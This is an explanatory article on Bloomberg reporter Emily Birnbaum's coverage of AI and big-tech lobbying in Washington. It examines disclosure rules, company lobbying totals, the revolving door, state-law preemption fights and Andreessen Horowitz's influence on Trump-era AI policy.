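# Emily Birnbaum's reporting on AI industry lobbying in Washington

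## Emily Birnbaum's work and how US lobbying is recorded

Emily Birnbaum is a Washington reporter for Bloomberg News who covers how technology companies try to influence the US government. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, her subjects have included AI companies and their investors. Both groups lobby Congress and the White House over how much the government should regulate AI, and both now spend heavily on elections.

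Birnbaum covered technology policy at The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, and then for about a year at the technology site Protocol. Politico hired her in spring 2021 to report on tech lobbying. In *Politico hires Protocol's Birnbaum* (2021), Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News quoted her as wanting to focus on how very large companies were "trying to get their way in Washington". She started on the same beat at Bloomberg on 11 July 2022, as Roush reported in *Bloomberg hires Birnbaum to cover tech lobbying and influence* (2022). Her work there ranges well beyond AI. Of the six latest stories on her Bloomberg Government author page in late October 2025, five were about the federal government shutdown and one was about donors to President Trump's White House ballroom.

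### Two investigations from 2022

In December 2022, Birnbaum published *How Big Tech Defeated The Biggest Antitrust Push In Decades*, which attributed the failure of two antitrust bills largely to lobbying (Birnbaum, 2022). Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Charles Grassley, a Republican, had sponsored both bills. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta from using their platforms to disadvantage competitors, and the Open App Markets Act would have reduced Apple's and Google's control over their app stores. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bills by 16 votes to 6 and 20 to 2, but neither got a vote of the full Senate. Birnbaum interviewed 45 lawmakers, congressional aides, lobbyists, technology experts and advocates for the story, which the Los Angeles Times (2022) carried in full.

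The four companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years. In September, Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) had put spending against the legislation at $95 million. The companies spent more on advertising than on lobbying, $130 million according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, most of it in swing states such as Georgia and Arizona. The small technology companies and consumer groups on the other side spent $2 million on ads.

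Birnbaum also learned from interviews how the companies used the money. Their lobbyists warned Democrats that the bills would hurt marginalized groups and weaken online privacy, and talked to Republicans about free speech and free markets. Apple funded a free-market group, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, to launch a campaign arguing that the bills would leave phones open to hacking. Former national security officials on Google's payroll argued against the legislation on security grounds. In Birnbaum's account, the decisive moment came in spring 2022, when a group of internet law academics, some of whom had received Google funding, argued that the main bill could stop platforms from removing misinformation and hate speech. Four Democratic senators then pressed Klobuchar to amend it. A change on speech would have lost her Republican votes, and without one the Democrats withdrew their support.

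This is good evidence of what the companies did but weaker evidence that it decided the result. Birnbaum lists other causes, including partisan gridlock, animosity between lawmakers, and complaints that Klobuchar would not compromise (her office said it had made more than 150 changes). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the bills lacked the votes. Their sponsors insisted the votes were there, but Schumer never held a vote, so nobody can check. Chris Coons, a Democrat on the committee, told Birnbaum that the lobbying had been very forceful, but also that he sympathized with some of the companies' concerns. It is hard to tell from outside whether a senator was persuaded by an argument or gave in to pressure, and the same difficulty comes up with AI lobbying.

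The other investigation, which Bloomberg (2022) published under her byline on 19 September, looked at a single organization, the App Association (ACT), which presents itself as the voice of thousands of app developers. Four former employees told Birnbaum, on condition of anonymity, that Apple supplied most of ACT's money and played a dominant part in shaping its positions. ACT confirmed that Apple provided more than half its funding but would not give the exact figure. ACT's donors gave just over $9 million in total in 2020, so Apple gave more than $4.5 million if its share was also above half that year. ACT opposed the Open App Markets Act, which many developers wanted because it would have let them avoid Apple's commission of 15% to 30% on paid apps. ACT's executive director had previously lobbied for Apple.

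Apple's funding of ACT is better established than the extent of its control over the group, because ACT confirmed the funding despite having the most reason to deny it. ACT's president, Morgan Reed, said the idea that the group fronted for Apple "doesn't pass the laugh test", and its executives said they set policy by their members' preferences. Apple declined to comment. One of the harshest critics in the story, Rick VanMeter, ran a rival group whose members included Epic Games and Spotify, both in open conflict with Apple. Birnbaum returned to the app-store fight in April 2025, when Meta and several app makers started their own Washington lobbying group against Apple and Google. Fortune also ran that story.

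### What the law makes lobbyists report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, requires public disclosure of lobbying spending. No lobbying law required disclosure of the $130 million in advertising or the share of ACT's budget that came from Apple.

Lobbying records start with registration. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to influence federal decisions, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least a fifth of their working time for a client or employer on lobbying over a three-month period. A contact can be a call, a meeting or an email to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive-branch official. A company that employs such a person (an in-house lobbyist) must register with the Senate and the House within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm registers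 separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. People in Washington call these firms K Street, after the street where many of them had offices.

Bloomberg Law's *Former Schumer aide on Akin team lobbying for OpenAI* reported that OpenAI, which had not lobbied Congress before the fourth quarter of 2023, registered Chan Park, previously of Microsoft, as its only in-house lobbyist late that year and also hired the large outside firm Akin Gump.

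After registering, filers submit a lobbying disclosure report every quarter, due 20 days after the quarter ends. They pick general issue areas from a fixed list of codes and describe the specific bills or subjects in their own words. AI usually appears in those descriptions, so counting AI lobbyists mostly means searching text written with varying care. The report also lists the lobbyists who worked on each issue area and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they approached. When filers first list a lobbyist for a client, they must disclose any senior executive branch post or congressional job that person held in the previous 20 years. Reporters use this to trace the revolving door, the movement of people between government and lobbying jobs. Filers report political contributions separately, twice a year.

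A company with in-house lobbyists reports what it spent on lobbying, including what it paid outside firms, and an outside firm reports what it earned from each client. Adding Akin Gump's income from OpenAI to OpenAI's own total would therefore count the same dollars twice. A client with no in-house lobbyists files no spending report, so its lobbying appears only in the income its outside firms report. Filers round to the nearest $10,000. Companies can choose to use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes some state and grassroots work, so their totals are not always comparable.

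A good deal never reaches the reports:

- Filers do not divide their spending by issue. A company that lobbies on taxes, chip exports and AI gives one total for the lot. A figure for "AI lobbying" is therefore usually either a count of organizations that mention AI or the whole lobbying bill of companies that mention it among other things.
- Filers name the House, the Senate or an agency, but not the official they met, and they need not say what anyone said or asked for.
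- Someone who only gives strategic advice, and never contacts an official, does not have to register. A former official can tell a client whom to approach and with what argument and still appear in no filing.
- Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023 and told lawmakers that his industry needed regulation, months before the company registered anyone.
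- Chief executives seldom spend a fifth of their time lobbying, so their names rarely appear. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai both met members of the Judiciary Committee during the antitrust fight.

To expose hidden backers, the law requires a filer to identify any outside organization that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward its lobbying and actively helps plan or control it. But a group does not have to publish what share of its budget one company supplies, and ACT's executives say they take no direction from Apple.

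### Preemption, super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Much of the AI industry's lobbying since 2025 has been about preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws or bars states from making them. Companies that favor it would rather follow one national standard than fifty state ones, while opponents fear the national standard will be weak or never arrive. In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard, and an executive order followed a month later, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. A June 2026 commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), argued that preemption would still take a bipartisan compromise. It was responding to the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan.

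Election money falls under different rules from lobbying. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. The AI industry's best-known super PAC is Leading the Future. In 2025 it set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run ads about legislation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that those ads would promote federal over state regulation.

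A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may spend on politics as long as politics is not its main purpose. It generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings list the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Both sides of the AI debate use political nonprofits. *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) describes one that pays for super PAC spending in favor of tougher AI rules, and another, the Innovation Council, that defends Trump's AI agenda and does not have to disclose its donors.

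### Her stories about AI

Few stories about AI carry Birnbaum's confirmed byline. The main ones, together with two where her part is likely but unconfirmed, are these:

- 11 July 2023: Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) concerns AI as a campaign tool more than lobbying by AI companies. The full text, which Government Technology ran as *How AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper, More Dangerous*, describes consultants and lobbyists already using AI to draft speeches and plan lobbying campaigns, even though OpenAI had barred the use of ChatGPT for "political campaigning or lobbying" that March. Neither version shows a byline. The next day Birnbaum and her colleague Laura Davison discussed their reporting on a podcast, Bloomberg's *Chatbots And Deepfakes Are Coming For Your Election Cycle* (2023), and Birnbaum mentioned having spoken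 to a Democratic National Committee spokesperson, a source the article also uses. She very probably worked on it, but it is safer to call the story Bloomberg's.
- Mid-2025: Birnbaum and Seddiq, in *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, covered the attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's tax bill. Oma Seddiq is a Bloomberg colleague.
- 10 February 2026: Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, investigated the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in many AI companies. They found that White House officials and Republican aides regularly call its chief lobbyist first, which is something no disclosure report would show.
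- 28 March 2026: Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) contrasted a technology industry forum with a labor union one in the same week. Bloomberg's public page gives no byline, so this too is best treated as Bloomberg's.
- Late June 2026: Birnbaum and Bill Allison published their long article on AI money, AI-made advertising and public anger at data centers in the midterm campaigns.

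The list is probably incomplete, since most of Bloomberg's archive is behind a paywall. It has no articles from the almost two years after July 2023, and none later than June 2026, more than four months before the elections that the last article was about. It also doesn't include much counting of filings, which Birnbaum's colleagues at Bloomberg Government, including Kate Ackley, John Woolley and Caitlin Oprysko, largely do.

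## What lobbying filings show about AI spending and hiring

Birnbaum has no confirmed byline on any of Bloomberg's counts of AI lobbying. Kate Ackley, John Woolley and Ava Mandoli wrote the most complete count, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), a news brief published on 3 March, summarized its findings, and Caitlin Oprysko wrote an update in June. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), a January story on the companies' annual totals, has no byline on its public page, so it is safest to attribute it to Bloomberg.

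### How many organizations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 158 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. The Financial Times counted more than 500 in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 1,024 for all of 2025. AI lobbying almost certainly didn't grow slowly for a year and a half and then double in six months, even though reading these counts as a single series suggests that it did.

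All of these counts rest on lobbying disclosure reports, and they depend heavily on the search terms. For 2022, OpenSecrets found 158 organizations. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, published in May 2024, found 272 for the same year because it also searched for related subjects such as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. Tanglis and O'Grady added data centers and found 304, nearly twice OpenSecrets' count, even after merging some subsidiaries with their parent companies (Waymo with Google, for example).

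The Financial Times figure covers only the first half of 2025, so an organization that first reported AI lobbying in October would be in Public Citizen's total but not in the newspaper's. The newspaper also found about as many organizations in that period as in the first half of 2024, while Public Citizen found a 25% rise for the full year. Both could be right if most of the new organizations first reported AI lobbying late in 2025, but different search terms would explain the gap just as well.

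Tanglis and O'Grady used the same method for every year from 2020 to 2025, so their counts show the trend better than figures combined from different series. The annual counts were 315, 283, 304, 594, 821 and 1,024. The count was roughly flat until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and it has more than tripled since.

The best-known finding from the filings is that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists OpenSecrets counted in 2025, or 26%, reported working on AI issues, up from 11% in 2022. One mention of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers in a year is enough to be included, even if the lobbyist spent the rest of the year on taxes. The search also misses people, since a filer who lobbied on data centers may have written only "energy infrastructure". The 26% is a good measure of how far the subject has spread through Washington, but not of how many people work on it full-time.

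Many of those lobbyists don't work for technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51. In Public Citizen's earlier count, for 2023, technology companies made up only 99 of 566 clients. But corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs that Tanglis and O'Grady counted.

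### What each company spent

A company's own total is more reliable than a count of organizations because it comes directly from the company's report and doesn't depend on a choice of search terms. Most of the 2025 figures in the table come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic's 2025 total and most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia's 2026 figures come from Issue One (2026), a nonprofit that works on money in politics. The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) republished Issue One's first-quarter list.

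Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | about 18 | 4.4 | – |
| Alphabet (Google only in 2026) | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.4–2.6 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | nearly 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The AI specialists spent very little on lobbying at first. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025 and has since held roughly steady. Meta still spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

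These totals differ between sources and can change after the filing deadline. For the first quarter of 2026, Issue One reported $4.1 million for Alphabet, while Axios reported $2.9 million for Google, presumably because Issue One counts more of the Alphabet businesses that file separately. Issue One put the combined spending of 11 technology companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, up 10% from a year earlier, after one more filing added $740,000 to its first count.

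Third-quarter lobbying reports were due on 20 October 2026. Meta again spent the most of the big technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) in Semafor. Two sources give conflicting totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, puts it at nearly $6 million, with a record for each company.

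The lower figure is probably closer to what the companies reported. If $7.5 million is a 23% rise, POGO's second-quarter total for the three must have been about $6.1 million, but the table's figures add up to only $4.4 million. The most likely explanation is that POGO added the outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count the firms' fees twice. The Financial Times may have done the same when it put OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million. OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter of that year and, according to Axios, had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter before 2026, so its own reports for that half-year can't have totaled much more than $1.5 million. On either set of numbers, the three companies' spending was rising while Meta's was level.

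### Why Meta's total is not "AI lobbying"

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company. That total covers every issue its lobbyists worked on. In the second quarter, these included AI, misinformation, spectrum, legal liability for what users post, digital trade and children's online safety, as Axios (2025) reported. Meta spent the most in the first quarter, $8 million, which Axios (2025) connected with the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company. Its spending was already high in 2024, at $24.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025).

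The filings don't show how much of the money was spent on AI, but headcounts give a rough idea. Public Citizen found 55 Meta lobbyists who reported AI work in 2025, and Issue One counted 86 Meta lobbyists in total in early 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The periods and methods differ, but perhaps a third of Meta's lobbyists reported no AI work, and the others also worked on many other issues.

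Ackley, Woolley and Mandoli reached their figure of almost $130 million for 2025 by searching the reports of outside lobbying firms for a long list of keywords, including "chatbot", "GPU", "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses", and adding up the income on every report that matched. They left out the reports that companies file for themselves, so the figure excludes the cost of in-house lobbyists. Since firms don't divide their fees by issue, a firm that earned $60,000 from a client for work on AI, taxes and trade would add the whole $60,000 to the total. Bloomberg Government states this limit in its note on methods.

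Adding Meta's $26.29 million to the $130 million would count Meta's payments to outside firms twice, though the overlap is probably small. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 only Microsoft paid outside firms more for AI-related work than Coretsu, a startup that spent $610,000. Meta must therefore have paid less than that, or under 9% of the $7.1 million it spent on lobbying in the quarter. The overlap is a much larger share for Microsoft, which paid outside firms more than $772,000 of the nearly $2.4 million it spent overall.

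Adding the companies' own reports to outside firms' income from clients that file no report would avoid the double counting, but the total would still mix opposing sides. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. The $130 million includes both payments, so it is not the amount the AI industry spent.

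Bloomberg Government's numbers also don't form one continuous series. In *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Ackley and Woolley reported that outside firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025. The fourth quarter added a record $37.2 million, which fits the annual total. But Oprysko reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record at the end of that year. Either the method or the data changed between March and June 2026, so the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million isn't a reliable measure of growth in a single quarter. The 36% figure is safer, assuming Oprysko counted both years the same way.

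### Former officials and rivals' staff

Filings are most useful on hiring because they list individual lobbyists. When OpenAI started lobbying Congress in late 2023, it hired people who already knew the Senate. Its team at Akin Gump included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, and Ed Pagano, the Obama administration's former liaison to the Senate. Schumer was then leading the Senate's discussions on how to regulate AI. Bloomberg Law reported that the two lobbyists began work on 21 November, during the upheaval over Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. Chan Park, OpenAI's in-house lobbyist, had been senior director of congressional affairs at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

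OpenAI hired DLA Piper a month before it hired Akin Gump. Tony Samp, who heads DLA Piper's AI policy practice, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. The firm also employs Richard Burr, a former Republican senator who once chaired the Intelligence Committee.

In April 2026 OpenAI recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026), which described the company's approach as modeled on political campaigns. The story has no public byline either. Hires like these know how a large company lobbies. OpenAI has also wanted the contacts that former officials bring, and hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy.

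Anthropic has made comparable moves mostly through outside firms, hiring three at the end of 2025 and three more in the first half of 2026. Avenue Solutions, one of the first three, has mainly health care clients, and Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* noted that Anthropic had just released a health care product. The later three included Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the administration, which would explain the choice.

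Nvidia's clearest connections are also through lobbying firms. It is a client of BGR Group, whose defense practice is led by Dan Greenwood, who worked in the White House Office of Legislative Affairs during Trump's first term. Another of its firms, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, reported lobbying for Nvidia on international trade in semiconductors. None of this establishes that Greenwood worked on Nvidia's account, or that Babin ever called Schumer's office about OpenAI.

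### Whether the money buys influence

The argument that AI companies' lobbying spending influences policy rests mainly on Nvidia. The company increased its lobbying budget more than sevenfold in 2025, and that year Trump relaxed and then lifted the ban on selling its advanced chips to China. Lawmakers also dropped provisions limiting such sales from the annual defense bill. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents this as one of several cases in which policy changed the way the big spenders wanted.

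But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump several times that year, and those meetings may have mattered more than anything its lobbyists did. The administration was friendly to the industry, and Nvidia had become the most valuable public company in the world. The spending figures can't show which of these factors led to Nvidia's result. Nvidia also spent less than a fifth of what Meta did, so anyone claiming a simple link between spending and outcomes would have to explain why Meta needed to spend so much more.

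Anthropic is the best evidence against a simple link between lobbying spending and results. It outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters of 2026. In the first quarter it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models offline. Its spending seems to have followed its troubles with the government. The industry as a whole also had a setback in 2025, its first year of nine-figure lobbying. It wanted a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the ban was dropped from that summer's tax bill after Republican senators objected. Trump's executive order in December gave the industry part of what it wanted.

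Tanglis and O'Grady argue the strongest version of the opposite view, that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data show that most people lobbying on AI represent business, and it is reasonable to think this affects what lawmakers hear. But the data can't show that Congress would otherwise have passed a law. A fair amount of AI lobbying also isn't about regulation. Coretsu sells AI tools to the government, and Oprysko found that other newcomers were hiring lobbyists to pitch products to procurement officials or just to keep up with events.

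Filings are much better evidence of what a company is worried about. Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the main issues in its dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter, its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. A reader with no inside sources could have worked out from those two reports what the company's problems were.

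The information missing from lobbying filings may matter more than what they include. Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 lobbying firms by AI revenue in 2025, advises the defense company TurbineOne on its AI messaging but isn't registered to lobby for it, so those fees don't appear in any filing. Axios suggested that super PACs and gifts to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom may achieve more than lobbying under an administration that makes most AI policy itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Despite its access to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists only $1 million that year, about as much as the record companies' trade group.

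## What insiders told her about Andreessen Horowitz's influence

In their February 2026 investigation, Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which then managed $90 billion in assets, was regularly "the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. They called Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington.

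The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted the full paywalled story as *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (2026), in English that reads as if it had been translated twice. Many of its facts match other sources, but the wording isn't the reporters' own, which matters for two of the most serious claims.

### The first call and the "veto"

Birnbaum and Seddiq attributed the finding about the calls to unnamed current and former aides in the White House and Congress. McCune had the background for the role. The lobbying registrations collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* show that he worked in the House from 2013 to 2022, last in a senior staff post on the Financial Services Committee.

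One former White House official told the reporters that a16z could veto almost any proposal on AI. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Trump and his advisers listen to business and technology leaders but that only Trump can veto policy. McCune similarly said that nobody but Trump had made AI policy in the administration.

The veto remark has become stronger in the retelling. A July 2026 profile of Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, drops the "almost" and says McCune personally has the veto, while the reposted story says the firm does. The remark is one person's description, given without an example of a proposal that a16z killed, and is probably best read as a figure of speech. More people made the claim about the calls, and neither reply denied it.

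### The defense bill and the executive order

After Congress dropped the ban on enforcing state AI laws from the 2025 tax bill, the ban's supporters looked for another bill to attach it to. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating new language. They mainly hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

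According to a senior Republican aide, McCune was the first person outside government to get a call about this plan. He supported it and helped coordinate between then-White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senate Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz. Birnbaum and Seddiq's account rests on one anonymous source, but it is specific and fits what McCune has said in public. In a16z's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he called the earlier moratorium "the right thing to do" and said that people had misunderstood it.

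The attempt failed in December. Although a16z was first on the call list, it did not get the votes. Semafor later attributed preemption's defeat in 2025 to opposition among Republicans.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A person close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had helped with the order. In the reposted text, the firm helped draft it, but the Revolving Door Project, citing the same Bloomberg story, says only that a16z helped influence its contents. Drafting an order is a much larger role than making suggestions, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence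 that a16z helped draft this one.

a16z clearly wanted an order like this. The month before, Andreessen wrote on X that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's investments written for the Midas Project a month before the Bloomberg story, Johnston (2026) credited the firm with successfully pushing for the order.

Birnbaum and Seddiq also found a16z's legal thinking in the order. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under one of its tests, Pike balancing, judges strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. a16z has argued that state AI laws are open to challenge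 under this doctrine, mainly because a disclosure rule in one state can burden a developer in another. But the firm also cites several scholars and policy experts with similar views, so while a16z may have helped with the order, the government's lawyers could also have picked up the argument elsewhere.

### Alex Bores and the $50 billion threshold

The best-sourced episode took place in New York, where state legislator Alex Bores was sponsoring an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. To protect startups, Bores had already agreed to apply the bill's strictest provisions only to the largest companies. He asked a16z's policy team how the bill should define small, medium and large developers. The firm suggested counting a developer as small if it earned up to $50 billion a year from AI products. Bores told Birnbaum and Seddiq that this would have exempted practically every company in the world.

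Bores spoke on the record about an exchange he took part in, so his account is stronger evidence than anything the White House sources said. He isn't neutral, since Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps fund, was opposing his run for Congress. But the firm could easily have denied an invented figure, and Birnbaum and Seddiq's story includes no denial.

A threshold that high is hard to explain as protection for startups. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy and a former Facebook employee, comes closest to defending it. In a September 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he said that lawmakers often try to reassure the firm by saying a rule would cover only five or seven companies. He objects that this assumes only a few companies will ever build the most advanced AI, when a16z wants startups to compete there too. His objection is a reason to worry about rules for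 advanced models in general, but it doesn't justify calling a company with $49 billion in AI revenue small.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much narrower version of the bill in December 2025. The Revolving Door Project attributes the changes to lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others, and found that a16z had paid one lobbying firm $50,000 to work on the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group a16z helped set up, spent more than $350,000 opposing AI safety legislation in New York, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq. Because several companies lobbied for similar changes, nobody can say how much of the narrowing a16z caused.

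### Lobbying money and former colleagues

a16z spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, slightly more than Anthropic or OpenAI. The figure comes from disclosure reports and fits the other published totals. TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (2025) put the firm's 2024 spending at about $1.8 million, and the Revolving Door Project counted $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025 together. That leaves roughly $900,000 for 2023, the year a16z first registered to lobby. Not all of this was about AI. The firm also lobbies on cryptocurrency and defense procurement, and TechCrunch found the National Security Council among its lobbying targets from the second quarter of 2024.

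Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying spending fell to $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, below the 2025 average of about $880,000 a quarter, while Birnbaum and Seddiq were describing the firm as being at the height of its access.

The firm's personal ties to the administration cost nothing and don't appear in any spending total. Sriram Krishnan became a general partner at a16z in 2021, and Trump named him senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Fortune (2025) reported that he and Sacks produced the administration's AI Action Plan. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, runs the federal personnel office. Andreessen sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, where he can give the government his views without registering as a lobbyist.

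Sacks never worked for the firm, but people familiar with the matter told Birnbaum and Seddiq that he often met with its government affairs team. His friendliness with a16z is public knowledge, since he was a guest on its podcast, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), the same month Republicans were circulating the new preemption language.

The job histories are documented, but they don't show that Krishnan or anyone else acted on a16z's behalf. Birnbaum and Seddiq suggest that congressional aides were more willing to deal with the firm's lobbyists because they believed it was close to Sacks and Krishnan. If so, that reputation would have helped a16z even if the firm was less close to the two men than aides believed.

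### The case for "Little Tech"

a16z presents its lobbying as a defense of startups. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, argued that large companies use their political connections to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow, which locks out new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. The two founders promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

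The argument depends on compliance costs. McCune says a company with a thousand compliance staff can absorb a new audit requirement, but five people in a garage can't. Perault adds that many of the startups a16z invests in have no general counsel and nobody who follows legislation. He says he warned one of them about a state bill that would have more or less put it out of business, and the company hadn't known the bill existed. He doesn't name the company or the state, so the story can't be checked, but the general point is reasonable, since fixed legal costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. a16z makes the same case against differing state laws, which it calls a burden for big platforms but a threat that could "cripple Little Tech".

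The firm derives its main principle from this, that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Fraud committed with an AI tool is still fraud, and a company whose hiring software discriminates has still broken civil rights law. a16z wants agencies to enforce such laws fully and to have more money to do it. It opposes requiring developers to conduct audits or impact assessments, and most of all it opposes requiring them to get permission to release a model. McCune and Perault complain that people hear this as a call for no regulation at all.

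a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* turned the principle into a proposal for Congress. It came out less than a week after the executive order, as The Daily Upside noted. Congress would take the lead on how companies develop models, and states would police harmful uses within their borders. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were treating the roadmap as the starting point for a bill.

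Doug Calidas, the chief lobbyist of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, told the reporters that its disclosure requirements covered only the most basic facts. The text bears him out. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish five things:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- what it is for and what kinds of input and output it handles
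- which languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

Nothing on the list concerns dangerous capabilities or the results of safety tests. The roadmap suggests that a government office could test models for national security risks, including the ability to evade human control, but it doesn't say what should happen if a model does badly. Punishing misuse afterwards is also a weak remedy for a disaster too large for any penalty to make up for, which is the kind that most worries AI safety groups.

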